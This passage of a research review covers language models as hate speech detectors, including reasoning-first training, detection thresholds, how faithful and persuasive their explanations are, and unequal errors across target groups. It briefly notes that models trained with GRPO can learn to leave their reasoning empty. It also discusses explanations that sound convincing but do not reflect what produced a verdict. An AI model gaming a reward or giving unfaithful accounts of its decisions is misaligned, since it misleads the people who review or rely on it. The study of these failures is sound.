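In the oldest of these comparisons, GPT-3.5 did reason before answering, and its accuracy on Social Bias Frames fell by almost 7 points. Yang and colleagues don't report precision and recall for this test, but accuracy and F1 show how the errors changed, assuming that every response contained a valid label. When it reasoned, GPT-3.5 caught more offensive posts, equal to about 5% of the test set, but it also flagged more posts that annotators considered harmless, equal to about 12%. On Implicit Hate, the same calculation gives changes of only about 1% each way.

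### HateCOT: transfer to new datasets

In *HateCOT*, Nghiem and Daumé (2024) built a larger training collection for models that write the reasons first. They sampled posts from eight datasets and gave GPT-3.5 each post with its human label, the dataset's definitions and the annotators' notes. Unlike in the free version of HARE, GPT-3.5 always had to justify the label it was given. With three explanations per post, the collection has 52,137 examples.

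Half the examples are neutral. In trials with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, average macro-F1 on three unseen datasets was 0.64 with equal numbers of neutral and offensive posts, but 0.50 with four offensive posts for every neutral one. A model given mostly arguments that posts are harmful may learn to produce such arguments regardless of a post's content.

Before any of this training, the Llama models scored higher on HateCheck and HateXplain when asked to explain their reasoning first, but lower on Latent Hate, a set of tweets with much implicit hate. The cotton joke would suggest the opposite. Perhaps these small models could explain open insults but reached wrong conclusions about hidden ones.

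Training on HateCOT raised the 7-billion-parameter model's macro-F1 by 24% on HateCheck, 26% on HateXplain and 10% on Latent Hate. These are relative gains over the untrained model without explanations, so they combine the effects of the training and of writing the reasons before the verdict. The smallest models, Flan-T5-large and OPT-IML, did not improve and often got worse.

In a second test, models trained on HateCOT received up to 256 labelled posts per class from the new dataset, with explanations. Nghiem and Daumé compared the best of these models with the same kind of model trained on all the available labels, without explanations or definitions.

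| Dataset | HateCOT and 256 posts per class | All labels, no explanations | Share of the data used |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | 0.95 | 0.99 | 27% |
| HateXplain | 0.64 | 0.72 | 6% |
| Latent Hate | 0.66 | 0.64 | 7% |
| Types of implicit hate | 0.56 | 0.38 | 57% |

When the hate was mostly explicit, models trained on a full set of labels alone still performed better. On implicit hate, models trained to explain their verdicts did better, even with fewer training posts. This training would most help a platform with few labelled examples of a new kind of abuse, though using 64 posts per class or fewer could make a model worse than no extra training.

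### ExPO-HM: when explaining first lowers the score

By 2025, reinforcement learning had greatly improved reasoning in mathematics and programming, and researchers tried it on hateful memes. In *ExPO-HM*, Mei, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that the standard method did worse than training a model to give only the label. They then designed a training method that outperformed label-only training.

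The standard recipe is *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO). The model writes several responses to the same meme, each with reasoning and a verdict, and a program gives each response a reward *r* for following the format and for a correct verdict. It then compares each response with its group:

advantage = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Rewarding only the verdict gives the model little guidance, because a response can reach the right verdict while naming the wrong target or the wrong kind of attack.

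ExPO-HM adds three things to this recipe:

- *Policy manuals.* Before reinforcement learning, the model practises on prompts that contain a manual of attack types and target groups, with descriptions from the dataset's annotation guidelines. It learns to answer with the specific category, not just "hateful" or "benign".
- *A curriculum.* For the first half of reinforcement learning, the model reasons only about these specific categories. For the second half, equal numbers of category questions and yes-or-no questions follow.
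- *An entropy reward.* The program also rewards the model according to how decisive its verdict is after the reasoning, and whether it is right.

The table gives macro-F1 on the yes-or-no task for two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, an open model that accepts images and text. PrideMM is a collection of memes about LGBTQ+ people.

| Dataset | Size | Label only | Reasons first, GRPO | Reasons first, ExPO-HM |
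|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful Memes | 3B | 0.719 | 0.634 | 0.747 |
| | 7B | 0.750 | 0.745 | 0.811 |
| MAMI | 3B | 0.779 | 0.766 | 0.807 |
| | 7B | 0.781 | 0.768 | 0.823 |
| PrideMM | 3B | 0.743 | 0.721 | 0.756 |
| | 7B | 0.756 | 0.732 | 0.787 |

Models given ordinary training to write reasons before the verdict did worse than models trained only on labels in all six cases, although the gap was tiny for the larger model on Hateful Memes. When Mei and colleagues trained models to copy reasoning that had led to correct verdicts, those models did worse than a model trained only on labels and then asked to explain before giving its verdict.

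On Hateful Memes with the larger model, adding the policy manuals to GRPO raised the score from 0.745 to 0.758. Adding the curriculum then raised it to 0.784, and adding the entropy reward raised it to 0.811. The curriculum also nearly doubled the average response length, from 28 to 52 tokens.

ExPO-HM's advantage over label-only detection is less certain than it appears in the table. A stronger label-only system, which also looks up similar memes, scored 0.802 on Hateful Memes, 0.810 on MAMI and 0.778 on PrideMM, so ExPO-HM leads it by only about 1 point. The main comparison also lacks a label-only model trained on the same policy manuals, so some of the improvement may come from the extra information about targets and attack types rather than from the reasoning.

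#### Measuring whether reasoning settles the question

Mei and colleagues call their measure *conditional decision entropy*. After the model has written an explanation *e* for a meme *x*, they look at the probabilities of the possible decisions *d*:

H(*d* | *e*, *x*) = −Σ P(*d* | *e*, *x*) log P(*d* | *e*, *x*)

With two possible answers and natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.69 when both answers are equally likely and 0 when the model is certain. A system's score is the average entropy over 16 sampled explanations per meme.

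During training, a correct verdict receives the full bonus of 0.2 if the entropy is at most 0.1, which corresponds to at least about 98% probability on one answer. The bonus shrinks to zero as the entropy rises to 0.5, or about 80% on one answer. For a wrong verdict, the bonus increases with entropy, from a penalty of 0.05 for a confident error to 0.2 for a very uncertain one. A wrong verdict still misses the larger reward for being correct.

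Across 60 test runs, another language model tended to rate the explanations higher when entropy was lower (a correlation of −0.78). But entropy measures only how firmly an explanation leads to a verdict, so a persuasive argument for the wrong verdict also produces low entropy. After training, the larger model's average entropy on Hateful Memes was 0.019 for correct verdicts and 0.048 for wrong ones. The model was a little less certain when wrong, but an entropy of 0.048 still corresponds to about 99% probability on one answer.

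#### A second test on memes

Kmainasi, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection*, measured some of these effects separately. They gave GPT-4.1 memes with their labels, had it write the reasoning, and trained a smaller model on the result. On Hateful Memes, adding specific categories and explanations to the training data raised macro-F1 from 0.75 to 0.77, adding the reasoning raised it to 0.78, and reinforcement learning with GRPO raised it to 0.80. On Arabic propaganda memes, adding the reasoning raised macro-F1 from 0.51 to 0.54.

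Their reward includes a length term because a model trained with GRPO can learn to leave its reasoning empty. The term penalizes very short reasoning but does not reward length beyond a minimum. On the Arabic memes, plain classifiers were still more accurate, while the reasoning model's scores were more even across the classes.

### Newer comparisons on text

In results on text from 2025 and 2026, telling a model to think step by step sometimes improved detection and sometimes made it worse. More specific instructions about what to check worked better.

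Patel, Mehta and Blackburn (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism*, tested eight open models on 11,315 tweets, 17% of them antisemitic under the definition of the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance. "Let's think step by step" gave mixed results. Their own prompt, *Guided-CoT*, instead lists five steps:

1. Break the post down to understand how it is written.
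2. Look for sarcasm, criticism, coded language, quotations and news reporting.
3. Decide whether the author is promoting antisemitism or raising awareness of it.
4. Compare the post with the definition and its examples.
5. Judge the author's attitude towards the Jewish community.

When each model classified every tweet 30 times and the majority label was used, the guided prompt beat the plain step-by-step prompt for all six models, by 0.03 to 0.13 in F1. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, reached an F1 of 0.66. On an earlier version of the dataset, it had a precision of 0.68 and a recall of 0.78, compared with 0.62 and 0.80 for a version of GPT-3.5 that other researchers had trained on the task. Llama's F1 was higher because it raised fewer false alarms, although it had slightly more misses.

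It's unclear how much of this is due to reasoning. Every prompt let the model write freely before giving its label, so none tested a direct answer. The guided prompt also contains advice, such as the warning about quotations, that might help even if the model answered immediately. Leaving out the second, third or fifth step lowered the scores, but leaving out the fourth, which tells the model to apply the definition, may have improved most of them.

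Built-in reasoning gave no clear advantage either. QwQ 32B, a reasoning model, had the same F1 (0.58) as Mistral 24B, a non-reasoning model, but wrote about twice as many tokens per tweet. All eight models misclassified 260 tweets in the same way under the guided prompt. A quarter of these were quotations or news reports, even though the second step of the prompt is to look for them.

*Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (2026) tested prompts on 868 posts for hate speech in the legal sense. Ordinary prompts usually caught 89% or more of the illegal posts, but most of their flags were wrong. The alternative, Rulemapping, makes the model follow the structure of the legal rule. These are the results for Mistral Large:

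| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt without added context | 0.35 | 0.89 |
| Prompt with long context | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Rulemapping | 0.86 | 0.89 |

With ordinary prompts, the reasoning models in the test, such as GPT-5 mini, flagged too much, as the other models did. Under Rulemapping, GPT-5 mini began to flag too little, while DeepSeek V3 still flagged too much. The gain in precision resembles the one Paschalides and colleagues got by splitting definitions into questions. However, their method often missed many hateful posts, whereas Mistral Large lost no recall under Rulemapping.

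Reasoning may work less well on longer posts. In *Beyond the Flag* (2026), which rates suicide risk rather than hate, step-by-step reasoning significantly lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's macro-F1 on long Reddit posts, to 0.435. GPT-5.5, which reasons by default, scored 0.505 and ranked in the middle. Both forms of reasoning did comparatively better on short statements, possibly because a long story gives a model more chances to drift from the rating scale.

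Another way to limit one-sided reasoning is to require arguments for both sides. *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026) has a "prosecutor" and a "defender" debate each post, which combines text and images, before the verdict. This improved nearly all the models tested, including recent ones such as GPT-5. A debate requires several rounds of generation for each post, so a platform would probably reserve it for hard cases, as Wang and colleagues do with their slower methods.

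### Accuracy can rise while detection gets worse

Reasoning before the verdict could hurt a platform that must keep false alarms very low, even if it improves average accuracy. Chegini and colleagues tested models with and without reasoning on datasets of chatbot prompts and responses. They set each model's threshold so that it flagged at most 1% of safe texts. Under that limit, a Llama 3 model trained for the task caught 40.0% of the unsafe texts without reasoning and 13.8% with it. QwQ 32B, which had no special training, caught 30.6% without reasoning and 16.8% with it.

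The cause is overconfidence. Direct answers often had moderate scores, so raising the threshold removed many false alarms and kept the clearest cases. Reasoning pushed nearly all scores towards 0 or 1, even when the verdict was wrong, so no threshold could separate the false alarms from the correct flags. ExPO-HM made confident errors despite an entropy reward meant to reduce overconfidence, which suggests that hate detectors could have the same problem.

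The 1% limit is also lenient for hate speech. Hateful posts are so rare on Twitter that 1% of the harmless posts would outnumber all of them by more than three to one. Neither the main comparison of GPT-5.1 by Tonneau and colleagues nor the test of GPT-6 Sol by Paschalides and colleagues varied the reasoning, so neither shows how reasoning would affect current models' performance on hateful posts at such a limit.

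Chegini and colleagues found two partial remedies. The first is to average a model's scores with and without reasoning. This kept most of the benefits of both when they tested it on checking answers against source documents, but it requires two runs for every text. The second avoids the extra run by telling the model to answer "unsafe" only if it is at least 90% certain. On ToxicChat at the 1% limit, QwQ with reasoning caught 40.1% of unsafe texts when given this instruction, up from 21.5%, but direct answers still did better overall.

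## Whether the written explanations are sound and how readers respond

A platform could show a model's explanation of its verdict to a moderator, or to the person whose post it removed. Suppose a model flags every post that contains the word "Muslims". It flags "Muslims are ruining this town" and writes that the author blames a whole religion for local problems. A moderator would probably find this convincing, and a human annotator might have given the same reason. But the model would also have flagged "Muslims are holding a bake sale in this town", so the reason it wrote isn't what produced the verdict.

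An explanation is *plausible* if it sounds convincing to a reader, and *faithful* if it reflects what produced the decision. If a model flagged a post because it contained the word "Muslims", giving that as the explanation would be faithful but unconvincing, and an engineer would learn more from it than from a convincing explanation that was unfaithful. Researchers can also check whether an explanation matches the reasons human annotators gave, which is the easiest check to automate.

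### Similarity to human reasons

BLEU, a score from machine translation, counts how many short word sequences in a generated text also appear in a human reference text. Suppose an annotator writes that a post implies "Muslims are terrorists". The explanation "Muslims are not terrorists" shares three of its four words with that reference but means the opposite, while "The post treats a whole religion as violent" is correct but shares none.

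BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words, so it can count "violent" as close to "terrorists". It may still give a high score to a sentence that adds a "not" or names the wrong group, because nearly all the words match. Both scores also drop when the model gives a good reason that the annotator didn't write down. Roy and colleagues found that definitions made explanations less similar to the annotators', but this doesn't necessarily mean the explanations got worse. Neither score can measure faithfulness, because neither uses the model's decision.

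### Testing for faithfulness

Researchers usually test whether an explanation is faithful by changing the input. If a model's explanation for flagging a post cites a certain phrase, they delete the phrase and check whether the verdict changes. Mothilal, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs*, argue that such tests are poorly suited to free-text explanations of toxicity. The reason may not correspond to particular words, several reasons may work together, and it is hard to write altered versions of a post that still make sense.

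In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) scored models' explanations with two published faithfulness metrics and found that the metrics could differ substantially on which explanations were faithful. Their tasks included commonsense questions and mathematics but not hate speech, though there is no obvious reason to expect better agreement there.

Mothilal and colleagues ran a more modest test of whether models are consistent about their own reasons. Three Llama models and Ministral 8B first judged whether a text was toxic and listed their reasons. The researchers then asked each model whether the list was enough to justify its verdict, and whether each reason was enough by itself. All the models gave plausible reasons at first. Llama 3.3 70B then accepted its full list for more than 90% of the texts. Llama 3.1 8B rated its list sufficient for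 about 40 to 60% of texts, but added further reasons at least 80% of the time. Ministral accepted its original list only three times across five datasets.

All four models did badly when asked about single reasons. To pass the test on a toxic text, a model has to say that any one reason is enough, since a single violation makes a text toxic. That standard doesn't apply to hate speech, where a model would be right to say that "it contains an insult" is not enough. Consistent explanations also aren't necessarily faithful, because a model could repeat the same false account of its decision every time.

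### HateXScore

Hu and Lee (2026), in *HateXScore*, combine several checks into one score for explanations of hate speech verdicts. The score is the plain average of four components, each between 0 and 1:

- *Hate-type check* is 1 if the explanation states a conclusion, such as "the text is hateful". A program looks for set phrases.
- *Quotation faithfulness* measures whether the quoted words matter. A program masks them in the post and asks the model again how likely the post is to be hateful. For a hateful verdict, the score is the change in that probability. An explanation that quotes nothing, or the entire post, gets 0.
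- *Target-group identification* is 1 if the explanation names a group on a list of protected groups and connects it to the hateful content. The default list comes from the United Nations, and a platform can substitute its own.
- *Consistency check* is 1 for a hateful verdict if quotation faithfulness is at least 0.3 and the explanation identifies a target group.

Take the invented post "Muslims are vermin and should leave the country". A model writes that "Muslims are vermin" dehumanizes people for their religion, and concludes that the text is hateful. It gives the full post a 95% probability of being hateful, and 35% once the quoted words are masked. Quotation faithfulness is therefore 0.60, the other three components are 1, and the total is

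(1 + 0.60 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.90

If the demand to leave the country had kept the probability at 85%, quotation faithfulness would fall to 0.10 and the consistency check to 0. The explanation would then score 0.53, although it correctly describes the first half of the post. A post with two separate attacks can therefore make a good explanation look unfaithful. Masking also tests only which words the explanation quotes. For the model that flags every mention of Muslims, masking "Muslims are ruining this town" would change the probability a great deal, whatever reason the model gave for quoting it.

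The score is less trustworthy for non-hateful verdicts. For these, quotation faithfulness is 1 minus the change in probability, so quoting any irrelevant phrase scores close to 1. The published consistency rule requires quotation faithfulness to be *below* 0.3 and the explanation to name no group, so a good explanation of a harmless post would usually fail. The published results can't come from this rule, because in one test GPT-4o labelled almost the whole HASOC dataset non-hateful and averaged 0.996 for consistency, despite averaging 0.89 for quotation faithfulness and 0.85 for target groups. The program presumably applies a different rule.

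#### Explicit, implicit and non-English hate

Hu and Lee scored seven models, all now old, on six datasets. These are the results for three of them, with accuracy in brackets.

| Dataset | Kind of hate | GPT-4o | Llama 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | explicit | 0.88 (77%) | 0.83 (64%) | 0.58 (67%) |
| HateCheck | explicit | 0.90 (92%) | 0.85 (93%) | 0.55 (85%) |
| Latent Hatred | implicit | 0.83 (72%) | 0.78 (65%) | 0.57 (40%) |
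| HASOC | implicit | 0.83 (56%) | 0.71 (59%) | 0.53 (57%) |
| ToxiCN | Chinese | 0.91 (69%) | 0.48 (66%) | 0.55 (65%) |
| KOLD | Korean | 0.94 (74%) | 0.56 (53%) | 0.41 (55%) |

On explicit hate, a model can get the label right and still explain it badly. Mistral was 85% accurate on HateCheck, but masking the words it quoted barely changed its labels (a quotation faithfulness of 0.16). On implicit hate, GPT-4o identified a target group in only 53% of its HASOC explanations. Hu and Lee take this as a sign that indirect attacks are hard to explain, but GPT-4o also labeled most of these posts harmless, and a harmless post may have no target.

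Llama's low scores in Chinese and Korean come largely from the simplest component, a stated conclusion, which the program found in only 54% of the Chinese explanations and 47% of the Korean ones. The problem may therefore be partly one of format.

Three experts rated 600 of GPT-4o's explanations, and their judgments agreed with the automatic ones about as well as with each other. For quotation faithfulness, this agreement is weaker support than it seems. It mostly concerns plausibility, because the experts could judge whether a quoted phrase should affect the verdict but could not see whether it did.

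The experts also gave their own verdicts. When the model disagreed with the dataset's label, they sided with the model 75% of the time if its explanation scored above 0.5, and 23% otherwise. One such post in Latent Hatred reads "hate white people" and is labeled non-hateful, probably by mistake. A high score could help researchers find labels like this one. But the experts had read the model's explanation before deciding, and it may have persuaded them.

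### The GPT-3 survey

In *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023) measured that kind of persuasion with 2,400 crowdworkers in the United States. They took 100 tweets from HateXplain, 25 for each possible split of three annotators' votes between hateful and normal. They had GPT-3, the model that preceded ChatGPT, write explanations that argued for a given verdict, whether or not it was correct. They used a direct prompt ("explain why this tweet is hateful") and a step-by-step prompt for these explanations, and a third prompt to get only the tweet's context.

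Different people rated each version on scales from 1 to 5, with three raters per tweet. Direct explanations of why a hateful tweet was hateful scored well: 3.9 for fluency, 3.8 for informativeness, 3.7 for soundness and 3.6 for persuasiveness. This table shows how hateful people found the tweets themselves.

| What people saw with the tweet | Non-hateful tweets | Hateful tweets |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.16 | 3.96 |
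| Direct, argues hateful | 3.64* | 3.94 |
| Direct, argues non-hateful | 2.73* | 3.57* |
| Direct, both sides | 3.14 | 3.97 |
| Step by step, argues hateful | 3.25 | 4.39* |
| Step by step, argues non-hateful | 2.69* | 3.81 |
| Step by step, both sides | 3.13 | 4.11 |
| Context only | 2.82* | 4.05 |

*Significantly different from no explanation.

Wrong explanations changed how hateful people judged tweets to be. A direct argument that a harmless tweet was hateful raised its rating by about half a point, and an argument that a hateful tweet was harmless lowered its rating by 0.4. The arguments that hateful tweets were harmless had this effect even though people gave them only 2.3 for persuasiveness.

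The survey's best-known result is that explanations led people to misclassify roughly 20% of tweets. A tweet counted as misclassified when the majority of three raters who saw an explanation disagreed with the majority of three who did not. With so few raters and such divisive tweets, some of those majorities would have differed even without explanations. A second group of raters who saw no explanations would have shown how many. The shifts in average ratings are better evidence that explanations influence readers.

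Arguments for both sides left the average ratings almost unchanged, and Wang and colleagues recommend showing both. Their step-by-step version caused fewer misclassifications than the direct version, but it averaged 173 words, and 69 of the 300 people who received it rated the tweet without scrolling to the end.

### Explain the Flag

In *Explain the Flag*, Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues (2026) built vocabularies of terms that demean a group, which the model uses as a basis for its explanations. The vocabularies have 3,904 entries in English, 1,644 in French and 288 in Greek. The terms come from Wiktionary, and each entry describes its term's offensive and harmless meanings.

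The system checks each post in two ways. The first check searches for terms from the vocabulary and passes any match, with the term's description, to a language model to determine whether the post uses the term hatefully. The second uses the model without the vocabulary to determine whether the post attacks anyone for their identity. Either check can flag a post. If both do, the model merges their explanations into one paragraph.

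Eighteen people from organizations that work on hate speech and online safety labelled 1,600 tweets and rated the system's explanations from 1 to 5. These are the results with Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older Anthropic model.

| Language | Precision | Recall | Explanation quality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.92 | 0.89 | 4.24 | 4.66 |
| French | 0.96 | 0.91 | 4.45 | 4.65 |
| Greek | 0.75 | 0.92 | 3.35 | 4.12 |

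The vocabulary improved detection, raising F1 from 0.84 to 0.90 in English and by 2 points in each of the other languages. The raters only compared explanations from two versions of the full system, one with Claude and one with small Llama-based models, so their scores don't show whether the vocabulary made the explanations better.

In Greek, a quarter of the flags were wrong, and the explanations for them lowered the quality rating. The fluency rating fell less, so readers couldn't rely on clumsy writing to spot a wrong flag. Raters who gave low scores mostly complained of irrelevant information in English and Greek and of wordiness in French. Some also wrote that the explanations exaggerated how toxic a post was. Liartis and colleagues connect this to the system's tendency to flag borderline posts, and note that explanations for wrong flags tended to add details to justify the decision.

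The prompts may contribute to the exaggeration, because the vocabulary descriptions emphasize why a term is offensive and the model is instructed to reuse their wording. The prompts also make the explanations' faithfulness doubtful. When the model judges a vocabulary term, it works out the meaning, gives a verdict, and then writes an explanation that must not refer to the earlier steps, so the reader never sees the reasoning that came before the verdict. An operator can still confirm that the program found the term in the post.

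### Moderators and people who report posts

Professional moderators may react differently from crowdworkers. In *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024), 25 Snapchat moderators each judged 2,400 posts. A third of the posts came with no explanation, a third with the general policy rule that the post supposedly broke, and a third with coloured tags on the post. For "immigrants are parasites", the tags would mark "immigrants" as the target and "are parasites" as a dehumanizing comparison.

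The policy rule made no difference to speed, and 12% of the moderators said they ignored it altogether. The tags saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of the usual 18 seconds, and 84% of the moderators preferred them. Accuracy didn't change significantly with either kind of explanation, even for the harmless posts and for the hateful posts that Calabrese and colleagues had deliberately paired with wrong explanations. The study therefore showed no sign of the persuasion seen in the GPT-3 survey.

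Experience may be one reason and the format another, since a moderator can check a tag against the post at a glance. But human annotators supplied the tags, and four in five posts had a correct one. The best model then available for producing such tags had an F1 of about 0.53, so automatic tags might have saved less time.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to let people report illegal content and give reasons. In a newer experiment, described in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026), 450 ordinary users in Germany reported posts that broke German criminal law. Hate speech was one of four kinds of case. One group saw a single legal provision suggested by AI, with a short rationale. Another saw AI arguments for and against several provisions, with none preselected, and a third had no help. Each person with AI help received correct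 advice on one illegal post and wrong advice on another.

| | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong | Median time with correct advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One suggestion with a rationale | 87% | 46% | 204 seconds |
| Arguments for and against | 82% | 74% | 236 seconds |

The 5-point difference with correct advice was not statistically significant, but the 28-point difference with wrong advice was. Taking the percentages at face value, arguments for and against lead to more correct reports overall when the AI is wrong more than about 14% of the time. However, the two designs also differed in that only one highlighted an answer, and removing the highlighted answer might have produced much of the benefit by itself.

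Wrong advice did the most damage when it was nearly right, for example when it cited the law on public incitement to crime for a post that broke the law on incitement to hatred. Neither kind of help improved the reasons people wrote in their own reports.

### Appeals, audits and review

Explanations are most clearly justified for people whose posts a platform removes. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), a study of removed Arabic posts on Facebook, summarizes research finding that these users often receive no adequate reason. It also cites a finding that explanations of removals, whether written by a human or a bot, helped guide users' later behaviour. A stated reason also gives users something to dispute. But if that reason isn't faithful to how the model made its decision, a user may dispute one phrase when a different one triggered the removal, and rewriting the disputed phrase won't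 get the post accepted.

An auditor can compare a detector's explanations for two posts that differ only in the group they name. This may reveal unequal standards, but a model can also write equally reasonable explanations for verdicts that it reached by different standards. A safer test is to change the post, rerun the model and see whether the verdict changes.

Moderators depend less on faithfulness because they make their own decisions and can use any claim they can check against the post. Kath and colleagues suggest automating easy cases and giving moderators written reasons for hard ones, where intent or cultural context is unclear. Those are also the cases where a wrong explanation is most likely to sound right. Showing both sides would reduce that risk but take longer to read. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, the 173-word version from the GPT-3 survey takes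 43 seconds, more than twice as long as the Snapchat moderators spent on a whole post. Moderators would have time for that on only a small share of the queue. For the rest, tags on the post are better, if a model can produce them accurately.

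## Unequal errors across target groups

A hate speech detector can fail a community by missing hate against it, which leaves its members exposed to abuse, or by flagging harmless posts about it, which may include members' own conversations and replies that defend them. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) calls these failures under-moderation and over-moderation. A high false-negative rate is a sign of under-moderation, and a high false-positive rate is a sign of over-moderation.

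*Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) describes a test of AutoMod, the chat filter on the streaming site Twitch, with more than 107,000 comments from four datasets. AutoMod let through up to 94% of the hateful messages in some datasets because it relied on slurs to detect hate. It also blocked up to 89.5% of harmless messages that used sensitive words to teach or empower people.

### Three ways to measure a gap

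*Group disparity* compares error rates. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, add up how far each group's rate is from the average of all the groups:

disparity = Σ |rate for the group − average rate|

If a detector misses 10% of the hate against Christians, 10% against Jews and 25% against Muslims, the average is 15%, and the gaps from that average add up to a disparity of 5 + 5 + 10 = 20 percentage points. The total doesn't show which group is worse off. It also tends to grow with the number of groups, so a figure for three religions isn't comparable with one for two genders.

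*Individual unfairness* uses an identity swap. Researchers replace the words that name the group in a post and compare the detector's scores:

unfairness = |score of the original − average score of the swapped versions|

If a classifier gives a comment about Muslims a 70% probability of being toxic, but gives the same comment 50% when it is about Christians and 60% when it is about Jews, the unfairness is 15 points, the difference between 70 and the average of the other two scores, 55.

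The two measures can differ widely. Wang and colleagues trained a BERT classifier on Civil Comments. Its miss rates for toxic comments about women and about men differed by 12 points, but swapping the gender words changed its scores by less than 1 point on average. Most of that gap therefore probably came from other differences between the comments. For race, one training method cut individual unfairness from 3.2 to 0.5 points while the disparity in missed comments rose from 10 to 18.

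*Within-template excess error* measures how much more often a model misjudges sentences about one group than otherwise identical sentences about other groups. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, calculate it using HateCheck's templates, counting a wrong verdict as 1 and a right one as 0. For each template, they subtract the other groups' average from the one group's result, then average these differences over all the templates. Here is an invented example with four hateful templates and seven groups.

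| Template | Version about women | Versions about the other six groups | Excess for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | missed | all caught | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| 2 | missed | 3 missed | 1 − 3/6 = 0.5 |
| 3 | caught | all caught | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| 4 | caught | 1 missed | 0 − 1/6 = −0.17 |

The average is 0.33, so the detector misses hate against women 33 percentage points more often than the same hate against other groups. This equals the miss rate for women (2 of 4, or 50%) minus the rate for the other groups (4 of 24, or 17%). The comparison is fair because every group appears in every template, so no group has harder sentences than another.

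### Identical hate against seven groups

HateCheck has 421 templates that are identical across its seven target groups, 325 of them hateful and 96 harmless. In September 2026, Wang and Song tested four commercial models from Chinese companies on these templates. The prompt asked whether a text was hate speech, without defining the term, and requested a label, a confidence score and a brief reason.

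All four models looked accurate on HateCheck as a whole, with balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless statements) above 0.95. The excess errors below are in percentage points.

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Hateful templates where the verdict depended on the group | Excess misses, women | Excess misses, immigrants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.966 | 6.2% | 4.4* | 0.8 |
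| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.965 | 2.2% | 1.6* | −0.2 |
| Hy4 Preview | 0.959 | 10.5% | 8.3* | 2.9* |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.9% | 0.6 | −0.2 |

*The 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

For every other group, the excess misses were too small to distinguish from zero. Overall accuracy did not predict these gaps well. DeepSeek had the highest balanced accuracy but the second-largest gap for women, while MiniMax had the lowest accuracy and the smallest differences between groups.

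Hy4 missed roughly 10% of the hateful statements about women but only 1 or 2% of the same statements about other groups. If women and Muslims each received 1,000 hateful posts like these, a researcher using Hy4 would count about 900 against women and 985 against Muslims, and might conclude that women receive less hate.

HateCheck had already found this weakness in BERT classifiers in 2021. Wang and Song call the problem structural because it has reappeared in models with a very different design. MiniMax's result suggests that developers can avoid it, at least on these sentences.

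#### Personal dislike or hatred of a group

The models' explanations varied with the target group, as did their verdicts. Hy4 classified "I really can't stand women like you" as not hate speech because it expressed "personal dislike toward a specific individual". When the same sentence was about trans people, Hy4 classified it as hate speech, and its explanation cited strong aversion to a group.

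Wang and Song used keyword patterns to count contrasts between a model's reasons for different versions of the same template. A template counted if the reason given for the missed version was that the text did not attack a group or that the hostility was personal, while the reason for at least one correctly flagged version mentioned a protected group. Hy4 showed this contrast in 22 of the 30 templates where it missed the version about women and caught versions about other groups. DeepSeek showed it in 9 of 16 such templates and GLM in 4 of 6.

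The comparison itself produces part of this contrast. A model that has labelled a hostile sentence harmless has to explain why, and "it's personal" is an obvious reason. The prompt also listed the label before the reason, so the models may have written reasons to fit labels they had already given. Comparing missed statements about women with missed statements about other groups would be a better test, but the models made too few errors on most other groups for this. The miss rates are therefore stronger evidence of unequal treatment than the explanations.

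Swapping the group named in a test template can also change what the sentence implies. English speakers often say "that woman" just to point someone out, whereas "that trans person" draws attention to a trait. HateCheck labels a threat to murder "that woman" as hate speech, but a reader could reasonably doubt that her sex is the motive.

But the models didn't apply this distinction consistently. All four labelled "She should be killed" as hate speech, although HateCheck counts it as non-hateful because it targets no protected group. But GLM dismissed the threat to murder "that woman" as hyperbole about an individual. Hy4 also missed "Women are just so sickening", which is about women in general rather than an individual.

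#### Adding the definition

Wang and Song then repeated the test with HateCheck's definition in the prompt, which lists sex among the protected characteristics. The excess misses for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points for Hy4 and from 4.4 to 2.6 for DeepSeek, but barely changed for GLM. Neither decrease was statistically significant.

They conclude that the definition left the gap unchanged, which slightly overstates the result. The confidence intervals for both decreases run from a reduction of about 4 points to an increase of 0.5, so the definition may have helped a little, but it clearly didn't close the gap. Most of the remaining misses came with the same kind of explanation as before.

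The definition also raised Hy4's excess misses for immigrants from 2.9 to 6.7 points. It lists national and ethnic origin but not immigration status. Hy4 missed 13 statements that it had caught without the definition, and its stated reason was that immigrants weren't on the list. Hy4 was applying the definition as written, but HateCheck labels hostility to immigrants as hateful even though its own definition doesn't mention them, so these errors partly reflect an inconsistency in the test.

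A platform that lists protected groups in its prompt should therefore check how the list affects each group it means to protect. Leaving a group out can reduce its protection, and naming a group doesn't guarantee that the model will detect hate speech against it.

#### Harmless statements

The gaps in false positives between groups came mostly from differences in their test cases. On all of HateCheck, GLM flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people as hateful, and no more than 3.6% for any other group. But 8 of its 13 false positives for Black people were statements with reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. On the templates shared by all seven groups, the excess for Black people was 3.6 percentage points.

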